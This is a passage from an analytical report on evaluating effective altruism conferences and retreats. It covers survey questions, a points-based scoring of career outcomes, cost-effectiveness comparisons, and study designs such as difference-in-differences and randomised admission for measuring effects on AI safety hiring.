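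Still, the result is a reason not to rely on connections alone. Someone might hear at a talk that governments are hiring people to test AI models, read about the work for months and then apply. They would have no connection to report and might not think to mention the conference. Rodriguez nonetheless leaned towards focusing on connections, because people can learn about careers from websites and podcasts but have few other chances to meet in person.

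### When to ask

CEA's post-event survey comes too early to find out whether attendees got jobs. The EAGxNYC organisers reported that attendees had "high chances of new hires", which is about as much as anyone could know within weeks of a conference. When CEA published its summary of the 2024 Bay Area survey, it said it used the figures to estimate the impact of its events. A reader objected that attendees couldn't know the impact while still at the conference. CEA agreed that the wording was a mistake and changed it to say that it "tracks" the figures. It considers the follow-up surveys better for measuring impact and thinks the early ones are a decent guide to the quality of the event.

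A follow-up after three or four months can still be too early. In Henrike's case, CEA would ask her in September about a June conference, but Tom doesn't send her the vacancy until November.

Waiting longer also has drawbacks. A member of CEA's events team wrote in the discussion of the Australian survey that people often say in follow-up surveys that they don't really remember their conversations. This could mean that nothing important happened, but someone who goes to several events a year may also struggle to remember which one led to what. The staff member worried that surveying people straight after the event, a few months later and again after a year would tire them out. Later surveys get fewer answers than early ones, and people may have half forgotten what they are reporting, but the answers are about things that have happened, while early answers are mostly about hopes.

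CEA could ease this problem by recording attendees' hopes early and asking about the same ones later. Fodor and Tidmarsh recommend something similar. A commenter on their work suggested asking people just after a conference to name specific actions, then checking six months later which ones they had taken. Showing people what they wrote would also help them remember.

### A better set of questions

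The post-event survey should be short, because each extra question costs some responses. Five questions would be enough:

- **The current LTR question.** Its wording should stay the same so that CEA can compare new events with old ones.
- **How did this event compare with your ideal conference?** This comes from the satisfaction index, and would show whether a change in LTR reflects the event or just people's feelings about the movement.
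- **How many new connections did you make, and who were the most useful?** The number continues the existing series, and the names, which should be optional, allow CEA to ask about the same people later.
- **What do you plan to do in the next six months because of this event?** Attendees would list up to three actions, such as applying for a particular job, which CEA could check.
- **How likely would you have been to do each of these anyway?** It is better to ask before anyone knows how things turned out, because people who have got a job may exaggerate or forget how much help they needed.

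CEA could drop the value-of-time question to make room. The answers are hard to interpret, and CEA can choose between two conference formats without them by asking people who have tried both.

Six months after the event, CEA should contact a random sample of attendees instead of everyone. Each person would see their own list of plans and say which they had carried out, then answer the previous section's questions about recent contact, favours and jobs. Six months is long enough for most job applications to succeed or fail. With a sample, staff can follow up with people who haven't replied, which they could hardly do for thousands of attendees.

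Such chasing can work. Fodor and Tidmarsh sent an email, two reminders and a personal message, and offered a sticker and a donation of 50 Australian dollars to a charity of the respondent's choice. About 58 per cent of the people who had answered their first survey answered the second. If CEA sampled 300 of its 2,870 attendances in 2024 at random and got the same response rate, it would have 174 answers. That is about as many as it gets now by asking everyone, with far less room for bias. The real rate would probably be lower, since Fodor and Tidmarsh's respondents had already volunteered for one survey. Offering 50 US dollars to each of the 300 would cost at most $15,000, or about 1 per cent of the net cost of the 2025 London conference.

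To learn about effects that take years, CEA could add an optional question to the post-event survey asking returning attendees whether anything important has come of an earlier event. A commenter proposed this in the discussion of the Australian survey, and it would avoid sending another email. But the question would miss anyone who had stopped attending, including people who got a job through their first conference and were now too busy to come back, so CEA would still need the smaller survey after two or three years.

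## Scoring reported job offers, grants and projects

A connection count gives a contact who led to a job the same weight as one who never wrote back. The Centre for Effective Altruism tried to do better in its 2023 comparison of EAGx events and retreats. To compare their value per dollar, Ollie Rodriguez (then Ollie Base), who led the programme that supported both, scored the outcomes that attendees described in a follow-up survey in early 2023. About 90 per cent of the roughly 500 respondents had been to an EAGx event. None of the events was for AI safety alone, so only some of the outcomes concern it.

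### From written answers to points

Rodriguez scored the written answers on this scale:

| Points | What the attendee reported |
|---|---|
| 50 | Starting a project in a cause area that EA prioritises |
| 20 | Getting a job, internship or full-time grant at an organisation aligned with EA |
| 10 | Shifting their focus to such a cause area |
| 5 | Meeting a collaborator they intend to work with later |
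| 1 | Meeting someone who inspires them to take an opportunity or cause more seriously |

A "project" meant something like several months of full-time work by at least two people. Rodriguez rarely used the top score. He judged outcomes by the attendee's own priorities, so a job in animal welfare counted as much as one in AI safety.

In one of the answers that scored above 5, an attendee credited EAGxSingapore with their funding for independent research on AI alignment, and with the courage to apply to SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which accepted them. Other answers are harder to score. One attendee had started a project with ten people from the conference, and they had met every week since. Rodriguez gave this between 1 and 5 points, presumably because it wasn't full-time work, but a literal reading of the scale would give it 50. Another attendee wrote that AI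 safety researchers they met had helped them enter the field. That also scored between 1 and 5, though it could count as a change of focus. Rodriguez thought he might give different scores if he repeated the exercise.

He then reduced each score according to how likely the attendee thought the outcome would have been without the event. Suppose Henrike had met Tom at one of these EAGx conferences and had her new job by the time of the survey. A job is worth 20 points, so if she thinks it was 50 per cent likely anyway, she scores 10. Rodriguez scaled the scores up to the whole audience. About 450 of 3,568 EAGx attendees answered, so each answer stands for about eight people, and Henrike's job adds about 80 points. Finally, he subtracted the share of the value that he thought would have come about without CEA's support, which was 16 per cent for EAGx events. That leaves about 67 points. In symbols,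 an event's total is

P = (N / n) × (1 − e) × Σ sᵢ(1 − cᵢ)

where N is the number of attendees, n is the number who answered, and e is the share of the event's value that would have come about without CEA. For each answer i, sᵢ is the score and cᵢ is the attendee's estimate of how likely the outcome was anyway.

### EAGx events and retreats

Rodriguez compared the two kinds of event on points and on both kinds of connection. The costs include staff and organiser time. "Counterfactual" figures in the table exclude what would have happened without CEA.

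| | EAGx events | Retreats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 3,568 | 129 | |
| Cost per attendee | $880 | $1,573 | 1.8 |
| Cost per counterfactual connection | $152 | $310 | 2.0 |
| Cost per counterfactual impactful connection | $378 | $797 | 2.1 |
| Cost per counterfactual point | $1,219 | $1,711 | 1.4 |

Retreats cost nearly twice as much per person as EAGx conferences, so they had to produce nearly twice as many connections per person to be equally cost-effective. Retreat attendees instead reported slightly fewer, with an average of 6.8 new connections, of which 2.9 were impactful, compared with 7.1 and 3.0 for EAGx attendees. Rodriguez had expected smaller, more intimate events to do better.

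Retreats did better per attendee on points, the measure closest to careers. They produced about 119 points, or 0.92 per attendee, while the EAGx events produced 2,573, or 0.72 per attendee. That advantage of nearly 30 per cent per person was not enough to make up for the retreats' higher cost.

Rodriguez combined the three measures by giving connections 40 per cent of the weight, impactful connections 20 per cent and points 40 per cent. He trusted the plain connection count most because people gave about the same number when CEA asked again. His best guess was that EAGx events were 1.8 times as cost-effective as retreats, which is almost exactly the ratio of their costs per person.

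Part of that advantage comes from the discount for what would have happened without CEA, which was 35 per cent for retreats because their organisers were more likely to find another funder. The discount is appropriate for measuring what difference CEA's own money makes, but less so for a donor choosing between conferences and retreats in general, because the other funder would have had to pay for the retreat. Rodriguez warned other funders about this, and estimated that his ratio would fall from 1.8 to 1.5 if conferences and retreats had the same discount.

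### The virtual conference

It is unclear which events the 3,568 EAGx attendees went to. The analysis and *CEA Community Events Retrospective*, Rodriguez's introduction to the series, both list five conferences, in Australia, Singapore, Berlin, Rotterdam and Berkeley, but an appendix also gives results for a sixth, EAGxVirtual.

Five in-person conferences can hardly account for the total. EA Berlin reports 900 attendees, EAGxBerkeley had 600 at most, and *EAGxRotterdam 2022* (2022) describes a conference of up to 500. The Australian conference had 279 attendees in 2023, according to Fodor and Sarre's *Report and Data for EAGxAustralia 2023*. If it was about the same size in 2022, Singapore would have needed nearly 1,300 attendees to reach the total, but the largest in-person EAGx on record had 935. *Progress Open Thread* (2022), a discussion page for the virtual conference, puts its attendance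 at almost 900. Including the virtual conference leaves about 400 for Singapore, which is much more plausible.

The EAGx figures in the comparison almost certainly include the virtual conference, since the averages fit too. In-person EAGx attendees reported an average of 7.8 connections each and virtual attendees 3.7. Averaging five in-person conferences and one virtual one gives (5 × 7.8 + 3.7) / 6 = 7.1, the figure in the comparison. The same calculation for impactful connections, (5 × 3.3 + 1.5) / 6, gives 3.0, which also matches.

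Including the virtual conference makes EAGx look more cost-effective, because that event cost only $50 to $80 per person. Without its 900 attendees and roughly $60,000 of spending, the cost per EAGx attendee rises from $880 to about $1,150. Also removing its estimated share of the results gives about $170 per connection, $430 per impactful connection and $1,360 per point. In-person EAGx events still do better than retreats on all three measures, but with Rodriguez's weights the overall ratio falls from 1.8 to about 1.6.

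Attendees of the virtual conference averaged 0.4 points, compared with 1.1 at in-person EAGx events, and reported about half as many connections, but the event cost less than a tenth as much per person. Rodriguez called it by far the most cost-effective event CEA ran in that half-year. One commenter thought this might be the analysis's most important finding and regretted that it was in an appendix. Berezhnoi (2023) reports in *Progress Open Thread* that the next year's virtual conference drew more than 1,300 people.

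Another commenter pointed out that attendees' time is also a cost. If a virtual conference takes half as much time and produces half as many connections, both formats produce about the same number of connections per hour. Suppose an in-person conference takes 20 hours, a virtual one takes 10, and an hour of an attendee's time is worth $50. A connection then costs about $275 in person and $155 online. The in-person connection is less than twice as expensive, compared with about seven times as expensive when only the organisers' costs are counted.

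A low cost can also make a weak event look good. The head of one charity said it had run an online conference for 75 people for $200, but didn't know anyone who thought the format was any good. In the discussion of *How much do EAGs cost and why*, the manager of EA Global said that if CEA cared only about connections per dollar, it might run nothing but virtual conferences. The manager thought this would be a mistake, partly because people seemed much less likely to make big career changes after a virtual event, though this was only an intuition.

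The discussion page for the 2022 virtual conference has a few early signs of career changes. Two people applied to Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that helps people found charities, after hearing a talk about it. A third person signed up to a database for people seeking operations work and, a few days later, was invited to a recruitment round they wouldn't otherwise have found. On Rodriguez's scale, each of these would probably score at most one point, but if one of the applicants went on to found a charity, that could score 50.

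### A few outcomes make up much of the total

Outcomes are heavy-tailed when a few cases make up much of the total value. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the top three stories from each event made up 20 to 55 per cent of that event's score. At the Australian conference, three outcomes stood out and the rest were good but unremarkable.

The scale partly builds this in. If five people each report a different outcome, their scores are 50, 20, 10, 5 and 1, and the top outcome makes up 58 per cent of the total. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same outcome would make up a third. Rodriguez chose the wide gaps because he expected a heavy tail, and he acknowledged that finding one afterwards could be circular. Reading the answers made him more confident that the tail was heavy, and it's plausible that a new job matters many times more than an encouraging chat. But nobody can tell from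 the scores whether it matters five times more or twenty.

At a commenter's suggestion, Rodriguez reran the comparison with every score above 5 reduced to 5. This changed only 18 answers, all from EAGx attendees. The cost per point rose to $1,639 for EAGx events and barely changed for retreats, at $1,724, so the EAGx advantage almost disappeared. The EAGx total must have fallen by about a quarter. Since the 18 answers still counted for five points each after the change, they had originally supplied roughly half of all EAGx points, though they were only 4 per cent of EAGx answers.

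Too few retreat attendees answered, only about 50, to conclude that conferences lead to jobs and retreats don't. If 4 per cent of them had high-scoring outcomes, as at EAGx events, we would expect two such attendees, with a 13 per cent chance of seeing none. Comparisons between single events are even less reliable. An event with three high-scoring stories could easily have had one or five by chance, and the highest average, two points per attendee at a summit for organisers of longtermist groups, probably comes from only a few answers.

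For this reason, a commenter argued against judging organisers on rare outcomes, even if a funder values a new project at 50 times an inspiring conversation. The commenter compared this to air safety, where recent near misses may predict future crashes better than recent crashes do. An evaluator could follow this advice by counting job applications and interviews, which are far more common than hires.

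### Changing the scores

The table below shows how the points comparison changes under other assumptions. A ratio above 1 means EAGx events are more cost-effective. The result for capping scores at 5 comes from Rodriguez's own test, and the other results are rough estimates from his published figures.

| Change to the calculation | Retreats' cost per point ÷ EAGx cost per point |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 |
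| Double the 18 highest scores | 2.1 |
| Halve the 18 highest scores | 1.1 |
| Cap every score at 5 | 1.05 |
| Use the same funding discount for both | 1.2 |
| Remove the virtual conference | 1.3 |
| Assume people who didn't answer gained half as much | 1.1 |
| Cap every score at 5 and use the same funding discount | 0.9 |
| Add one new project, worth 50 points, to the retreat answers | 0.8 |

The assumption about people who didn't answer hurts EAGx more because only about 13 per cent of its attendees answered the survey, compared with nearly 40 per cent at retreats.

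The last row is the most striking. Each retreat answer represents about 2.6 people, so retreats would have scored higher if one more retreat attendee had reported a project they would never have started otherwise. The comparison on points is therefore close to a tie. The comparison on connections is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a few rare cases, but connections are a less direct measure of what CEA cares about.

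Rodriguez accepted that the results were sensitive to his scoring and wanted something more robust. He still thought it reasonable to give high scores a lot of weight, because CEA wants its events to help people get jobs and form teams. Another commenter disagreed with the weights and would rather have 50 people leave an event inspired than one person start a project. They also worried that organisers who wanted CEA's money would design their events around starting projects. Rodriguez tentatively welcomed this focus on projects, since he thought new members should try things out.

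Points also can't show whether either kind of event is worth its cost, because nobody knows what a point is worth. One outside valuation comes from Charity Entrepreneurship, which, according to CEA's review of 2022, accepted five co-founders it had found through CEA's events and valued each at $250,000 or more. If 50 points are worth $250,000, one point is worth $5,000, several times what it cost at either EAGx events or retreats. But Charity Entrepreneurship didn't subtract the value of what would have happened anyway, and it accepts only a few carefully chosen people, so the average new project is probably worth much less.

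### Guessing what would have happened anyway

The discount for what would have happened anyway depends on attendees' guesses about their own lives, and small differences between guesses can change the score a lot. Someone who thinks they were 80 per cent likely to get their job without the event scores 4 and someone who says 90 per cent scores 2, though few people could tell those two situations apart.

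If everyone understates the chance that their outcome would have happened anyway to the same degree, all the scores are too high but the ranking of events doesn't change. The ranking can change if the error is larger for some outcomes than for others. Suppose the 18 people with the highest scores thought on average that their outcome was 50 per cent likely anyway, but it was actually 80 per cent likely. Their scores would fall by 60 per cent, and EAGx events would cost about as much per point as retreats.

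One reason to expect such an error is that someone who gets a job through a contact remembers the contact but may forget that they were about to apply for three similar jobs. A commenter on the analysis raised this problem and added that people may also underrate changes in their own motivation. For example, an attendee who leaves a conference taking AI safety much more seriously might report only that they had a good time. Rodriguez agreed. He sometimes saw a remark buried in a list, such as a new interest in some career path, that seemed more important to him than to the attendee. He followed up with several people whose stories seemed impactful.

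CEA could replace some of the guesswork with factual questions, asking people with new jobs whether they knew of the employer before the event, whether they had already applied for similar roles, and how they first heard of the vacancy. Someone who had applied to Tom's organisation before meeting him would struggle to claim that the meeting was essential.

### How sure the scorer was

Rodriguez spent about 50 hours on the analysis and was about 75 per cent confident that EAGx events were more cost-effective than retreats. He thought the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 3, a much wider range than the 1.4 to 2.1 in the headline results. He gave a 30 per cent chance that EAGx events were more than twice as cost-effective, and at least a 10 per cent chance that retreats were better. Given how easily the points result changes, 75 per cent seems a little high for the retreats he studied,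 though the connection results support it.

He also ran both of the programmes he was comparing and scored every answer himself. Running them gave him a reason to want CEA's events to look valuable, but no obvious reason to favour conferences, and he had previously argued that retreats produced deeper connections. Inconsistent scoring is a more likely problem. A second person could have scored the same 500 answers without knowing which event each came from, and comparing the two sets of scores would have shown how much they depended on who gave them.

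### Cheaper retreats

Several commenters thought $1,573 per person was extraordinarily expensive for a retreat. EA Netherlands had run retreats for €260 per person or less, excluding staff time. Attendees reported 4.6 new connections on average, so the most expensive of these retreats probably cost about €57 per connection. Excluding staff time, the EAGx events in the analysis cost about $100 per connection.

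The argument resumed in December 2025, when *Against (most) community retreats (FBB #12)* cited the analysis to support conferences and one-day summits. A commenter replied with figures for a different set of CEA-funded retreats, whose median costs were about $137 per person for university groups and $214 for city and national groups. Another commenter had organised a retreat in France for 65 people at €156 each.

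Rodriguez agreed that his sample had included some very expensive retreats, which he attributed to high spending on community building in 2022. But conferences have become cheaper too. Hutton reports that recent Australasian conferences cost between $382 and $452 per person, not counting travel support. A conference that cost about $420 per person and produced roughly 0.85 points per attendee, as in-person EAGx events did in 2022, would cost about $490 per point. A retreat costing $214 per person would match that if it produced 0.44 points per attendee, about half of what the 2022 retreats produced. Cheap retreats for local groups may well produce less than that because they are less selective, but nobody has scored their outcomes in the same way.

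Some evidence for larger programmes comes from outside the analysis. In a comment on Rodriguez's companion post, David Moss of the EA Survey reported a correlation of 0.8 between how many respondents had recently used a programme and how many named it among the most important influences on their impact. Moss accepted that this might seem a truism, since people can't credit a programme they haven't encountered. The survey also counted every influence equally, so a retreat that transformed one person's career would count the same as a podcast that helped someone a little.

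The averages may understate a retreat's value to someone who already knows many people in the field. The charity head who disliked online conferences would have skipped every conference to attend one summit on effective giving, because he found it easy to make contacts but hard to deepen them. Another commenter, who had been to about five EA Global and EAGx events, said there was almost nobody from them they would ask for a favour six months later, but they still considered nearly everyone from a retreat a decade earlier a friend. Rodriguez thought in 2025 that retreats suit small groups whose needs the organisers know well, and that larger events are usually better for helping many strangers find careers in EA or AI safety.

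## Comparing attendees with people who did not attend

Evaluators can compare attendees with similar people who didn't attend, instead of relying on attendees' guesses about what would have happened without the conference. Fodor and Tidmarsh did this for EAGxAustralia, held in Melbourne in September 2023. The conference covered all causes, so the results are not specific to AI safety.

### How difference-in-differences works

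People who go to conferences differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups afterwards isn't enough. Fodor and Tidmarsh used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Here is an invented example, using the average number of EA events people went to in six months:

| | Before the conference | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 6 | 7 | +1 |
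| Non-attendees | 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 |

The estimated effect of the conference is 0.5 events, which is the attendees' increase of 1 minus the non-attendees' increase of 0.5. Comparing the groups only afterwards would give 3.5 events, but most of that gap existed before the conference. Looking only at the attendees' increase would give one event, but non-attendees also became more active, perhaps because local groups put on more events.

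The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference, which statisticians call *parallel trends*. Nobody can check this directly. If the attendees were about to take on demanding jobs and would have dropped to five events without the conference, the true effect is two events, not half an event.

### What the Australian study found

Fodor and Tidmarsh surveyed accepted applicants in the weeks before the conference, closing the survey the night before it began. They found non-attendees through a mailing list, Facebook groups and personal invitations, and also contacted people who had been accepted but didn't come. Sixty-five attendees and 69 non-attendees answered. About six months later, 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees answered again, so about 42 per cent of each group had dropped out. The final samples were about 14 per cent of attendees and 3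 per cent of the non-attendees the researchers had tried to reach.

The survey had 20 numerical measures. It asked how many EA events people had been to, how much they had donated, how many people in the movement they knew well enough to ask for a favour, and how important EA principles were in their lives. It also asked how much priority they gave to eight causes, including AI risk, and how recently they had done eight things, such as reading an EA book or applying to work at an EA organisation. None of the questions mentioned the conference, so respondents had less opportunity to exaggerate its benefits.

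Neither group changed much. The only significant difference was in donations over the previous six months, which rose by 43 Australian dollars among attendees and fell by 1,263 among non-attendees (p = 0.004). Fodor and Tidmarsh think this result is spurious because the first survey covered the end of the Australian tax year in June, when some people make their one large donation of the year, and the second didn't. When they excluded people who had probably done this, the gap shrank to 341 dollars and was no longer significant.

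For most measures, the researchers could rule out effects larger than about 20 per cent. Attendees had been to an average of 5.7 events in the six months before the conference, so a 20 per cent effect would be about one extra event.

The question about favours matters most here because it resembles the one CEA uses to count connections. Before the conference, attendees knew an average of 12.9 people they could ask for a favour. In-person EAGx attendees reported about eight new connections each in 2022. If the Australian attendees made as many and kept their old contacts, their average should have risen to about 21, but Fodor and Tidmarsh found no significant increase. Their sample was probably big enough to detect a rise of that size, because they found a highly significant difference of eight people between attendees and non-attendees before the conference.

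This result may arise because knowing someone "well enough" to ask a favour is a stricter standard than feeling comfortable asking, or because new contacts replace old ones. People also estimate the size of their networks badly. One non-attendee answered 200 in the first survey and 100 in the second. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that eight new connections give an attendee eight more people to call on six months later.

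### Groups that differed from the start

Before the conference, attendees went to nearly twice as many events as non-attendees and had volunteered and applied for grants and jobs more recently. Fodor and Tidmarsh suspect that the non-attendees were older and more often in established careers, but did not ask about age. A commenter argued that the comparison is invalid because groups this different would probably have developed differently even without the conference.

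One of the researchers replied that the method requires similar trends, not similar starting points. The conference could have had a large hidden benefit only if it cancelled out a decline that attendees would otherwise have had. The researcher could think of one plausible way this might happen, which is that people's involvement goes up and down and they sign up for conferences when it is high. We would then expect their involvement to fall back afterwards, so the absence of a fall would be a sign that the conference had worked.

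Staudt, Schumm and colleagues (2013), in *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Scientific Collaboration Networks*, studied researchers invited to seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science conference centre. Invitees published more and more until the seminar, and their output tended to fall after a few years, whether or not they had attended. This is probably because organisers invite people when they are most active.

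In the Australian study, though, the non-attendees should have shown such a fall too, because only about 3 per cent of those contacted completed both surveys, and those who did were probably unusually keen at the time of the first. Their involvement was stable, which suggests that involvement doesn't fluctuate much.

### Too few people

A study's *statistical power* is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A commenter used Willem Sleegers's calculator to estimate that the Australian study had 22.8 per cent power to detect a difference of 0.2 points on the survey's scales. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, which would require about 200 people in each group.

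The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where δ is the effect, σ is the standard deviation of the measure, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. The commenter's figures imply a σ of about 0.73, which gives n ≈ 210 for an effect of 0.2. Because δ is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

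An effect of 0.2 points isn't trivial, since it could mean that one attendee in five moved up a step, for example from last volunteering a few weeks ago to volunteering in the past week. Fodor and Tidmarsh had argued that their survey could detect real effects because it had found clear differences between the groups before the conference. The commenter pointed out that a weekend's effect is likely to be much smaller than those differences. One of the researchers accepted this, but thought the same design would work with a larger sample. The study is therefore good evidence against a large average effect on involvement, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

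### A population in balance

Another commenter thought the study would have found no effect even if the conference mattered a great deal. If the movement isn't growing, people who drift away offset those who become more involved, and the average stays flat. For example, 100 people might attend every year, 20 of whom would gradually lose interest if the conference stopped. A survey would show the same average involvement before and after each conference, even though the conference is keeping those 20 involved.

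One of the researchers replied that the effect should be strongest in the months just after a conference. The second survey asked about those months, while the first asked about the months before, when any boost from an earlier conference should have faded. The commenter expected no more than a mild peak lasting a few weeks. The researcher conceded that the survey couldn't detect years-long effects on regular attendees, but thought a bigger sample should reveal such effects among people at their first conference.

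First-time attendees would be worth studying separately. One person in the discussion said their first EAGx changed the course of their career, while a later EA Global in London was enjoyable but made much less difference. The researchers considered asking people whether it was their first conference, but decided against it because newcomers are often becoming more involved anyway, which makes it hard to tell how much the conference contributed.

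An attendee who took part in the study also pointed out that some people cannot become more involved, for example because they already work for an EA organisation and go to every event, or because they are single parents with no free evenings. Such people may be especially common at an Australian EAGx because the larger conferences are so far away.

### Involvement and jobs

Someone's work can become much more useful without their involvement increasing. One commenter was already donating half their income, helping to run a local group and volunteering at conferences when they moved into biosecurity, partly because of discussions with other people in the movement. They thought their new work was so much more valuable that they would probably not return to their old role even if they could donate five times as much. Most of the survey's questions would not have measured this change.

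The question about job applications is more relevant to careers, but getting a job can lower a person's score. Answers range from 0 for never having applied to 5 for having applied within the past day. Suppose Henrike had taken the Australian survey and had applied for a job two weeks before the first questionnaire. She would have scored 3. If she then applied to Tom's employer in November and got the job, her last application would be five months old by the second questionnaire in April, and her score would fall to 2. Someone who had been rejected and was still applying would score higher.

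The researchers wanted to keep the survey short, but one of them thought an open question about connections and opportunities from the past six months could have been very informative, though hard to quantify.

### Large effects on a few people

Fodor and Tidmarsh recognised that the conference might change a few people's lives and have little effect on anyone else. If it transformed 10 per cent of attendees, we would expect the sample of 38 to include about four of them. If those four each moved up two points on one of the scales, the average would rise by 0.21 points (4 × 2 / 38), which the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting. Getting a job through the conference is rarer still, and if 2 per cent of attendees did so, there was a 46 per cent chance that the sample included none of them.

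The researchers added that this possibility shouldn't distract from the lack of evidence that *most* attendees change. A conference that transforms a few careers may well be worth running, but an average of nine new connections per attendee is then a poor measure of its value.

### CEA's response

A member of CEA's events team admitted that CEA had not done a good job of sharing how it evaluates its programmes. The staff member called the null result useful because CEA often suggests that its events change people's behaviour and attitudes, and said it might be a reason to put more effort into producing other outcomes.

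CEA still didn't expect to change its theory of how events have an impact. The staff member thought the study was probably too small to support firm conclusions. They said CEA mainly wants attendees to find new roles, opportunities and collaborators, and believes much of the value comes from a few cases. But they acknowledged that CEA also aims for more donations and connections, and found it interesting that the study showed no lasting effect on either.

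This response is reasonable for jobs, since the study could hardly have detected them. It is less convincing for connections, which CEA has used for years as a leading measure of its events' success.

No one appears to have published a similar study of an EA or AI safety conference in 2025 or 2026. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit of 17 longer programmes that prepare people for AI safety careers, found that none had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. Randomised trials are possible in this community, though. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two by Animal Advocacy Careers, one of hour-long advice calls and one of a nine-week online course, although methodological problems limit what the results show.

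### How many people a study of hires would need

A better study would compare how many people in each group start AI safety jobs. If p₀ is the share who do so without the event and p₁ the share with it, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The table below applies this to some hypothetical rates.

| Start AI safety jobs without the event | With the event | People needed in each group |
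|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 8,200 |
| 5% | 8% | 1,060 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 40% | 55% | 170 |

If a conference leads to one extra hire per 100 attendees, a study would need more than the roughly 6,200 attendees that Li and colleagues counted at EA Global and EAGx events in 2025. A study is much more practical at an event for people who are already close to entering the field, as in the last row.

It would also help to count both how many people get AI safety jobs and how many months they spend in them. If the London conference got Henrike her job two months sooner, a count of hires two years later would miss that benefit.

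### People who were accepted but couldn't come

The easiest comparison group to use is people who were accepted but didn't attend. Like attendees, they applied and the organisers thought they were suitable. There were too few of them in Australia to analyse, but one of the researchers thought that combining them across all EA Global and EAGx conferences for a few years might produce a great one.

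If one in ten accepted applicants didn't attend, there would be nearly 700 absentees a year at 2025 attendance levels. If a third of them wanted to work in AI safety, about 230 a year could be compared with nine times as many attendees. Detecting a rise from 5 to 8 per cent would take about 490 absentees, or roughly two years of conferences.

CEA would have to check the careers of nearly 5,000 people, which would take about 800 hours at ten minutes each. It would be better to buy the data or check a random sample of the attendees. CEA already uses LinkedIn data for its growth figures, but lost access in November 2025 because of a problem at its supplier.

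The main weakness is that people's reasons for missing a conference may be connected to their careers. Someone who has just got an AI safety job may be too busy to come, and someone who has lost interest in the field may not bother. In the Dagstuhl study, years before the seminar, attendees already wrote more of their joint papers with each other than absentees did. Staudt and colleagues found no lasting rise in collaboration after the seminar in either group, even for ten seminars whose invitees had rarely worked together before. CEA could ask absentees why they didn't come and include only those with reasons such as illness or a cancelled flight, but that would leave a much smaller group.

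Hurricane Isaac made a much better comparison possible in 2012, when it led the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting less than 48 hours before the start. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used difference-in-differences to compare participants in the cancelled meeting with those in a similar political science meeting that went ahead, using data on 17,467 academics over four years. The cancellation made participants 16 per cent less likely to write a paper with someone else on the programme, a fall of 2.4 percentage points. But it had no clear effect on how many papers they published, and there were signs that they found other co-authors instead. A survey of attendees would have counted the collaborations formed at a meeting without showing that attendees might have found other co-authors if they had not gone.

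### Applicants near the admission cutoff

Another option is to compare people who were only just admitted with people who were only just rejected. Suppose CEA's staff scored applications from 1 to 10 and admitted everyone with at least 6. Among rejected applicants, 2 per cent of those who scored 3 later work in AI safety, as do 3 per cent of those who scored 4 and 4 per cent of those who scored 5. If that trend continued, we would expect 5 per cent of those who scored 6 to do so without the conference. If 8 per cent do, the conference probably accounts for the extra three percentage points.

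Comparing applicants just above and just below the admissions cutoff would be easier at EA Global than at EAGx conferences, where each local team handles its own admissions. It would cost little and wouldn't exclude anyone who would otherwise have attended. But it works only if staff record scores and mostly stick to the cutoff, and it needs more people than a randomised trial because only applicants near the cutoff are informative. Some rejected applicants will also go to an EAGx conference instead, which makes the effect of attending EA Global look smaller.

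If CEA can't supply scores, an evaluator could use the method of a study of government fellowships by The People Lab, a research group at Harvard. The study compares fellows from four programmes with similarly motivated finalists, using difference-in-differences and data from online professional profiles that cover up to 19 years of their careers.

The results would apply only to borderline applicants, who are probably less experienced than most attendees, so they would be of little use for estimating how much a conference helps a senior researcher who hires three people there. But they would be useful for deciding how large a conference should be, because borderline applicants are the ones admitted when CEA adds places.

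### Allocating places at random

Random allocation gives the most trustworthy comparison, because the two groups then differ only by chance. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested taking about sixty borderline applicants, admitting half of them at random, and paying both halves to answer a survey six months later. That might be enough to detect a large change in involvement, but not in hiring. With 30 people in each group, a conference would have to raise the share who start AI safety jobs from 5 per cent to about 31 per cent for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

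A commenter worried that borderline applicants would be unrepresentative, and suggested accepting 30 more people than there were places and then excluding 30 at random. Random exclusion could remove speakers and volunteers, and the commenter also thought that being turned away might push people out of the movement. If rejected applicants became discouraged and stopped applying for jobs, the comparison would also make the conference look more useful than it is. One of the researchers thought the loss from excluding highly qualified people would be too great, while another commenter thought good evidence would justify that loss.

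Economists have run a trial like this on CeMENT, a two-day mentoring workshop for women early in academic economics careers. About 80 people applied each time for 40 to 50 places. The organisers chose at random among suitable applicants within each research field, and told everyone so. Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, followed 365 applicants for four to fourteen years. The workshop raised the share with tenured or tenure-track jobs by an estimated 11 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 22. It had no clear effect on whether women had tenure at all, but made them more likely to have it at a leading department.

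The researchers found people's jobs through CVs, university websites and LinkedIn, and lost track of only seven people. But 28 of the 163 women who lost the draw got into a later workshop, so the two groups differed less than the organisers had intended. Ginther and colleagues therefore compared winners and losers of the original draw, then adjusted for how many in each group had attended. For example, if all the winners and a fifth of the losers attend an event, and 52 per cent of winners and 40 per cent of losers work in AI safety two years after the draw, the effect of attending is about 12 / (1 − 0.2) = 15 percentage points.

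CeMENT also shows that counting the connections made at an event could miss its benefits. *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?* (Ginther and Na, 2021) found that the workshop gave women an average of three extra co-authors before tenure. Hardly any of these co-authors were people the women had met there. Among 512 applicants, only 20 publications came from collaborations with other participants or mentors. The workshop's advice on careers and networking may have mattered more than the contacts.

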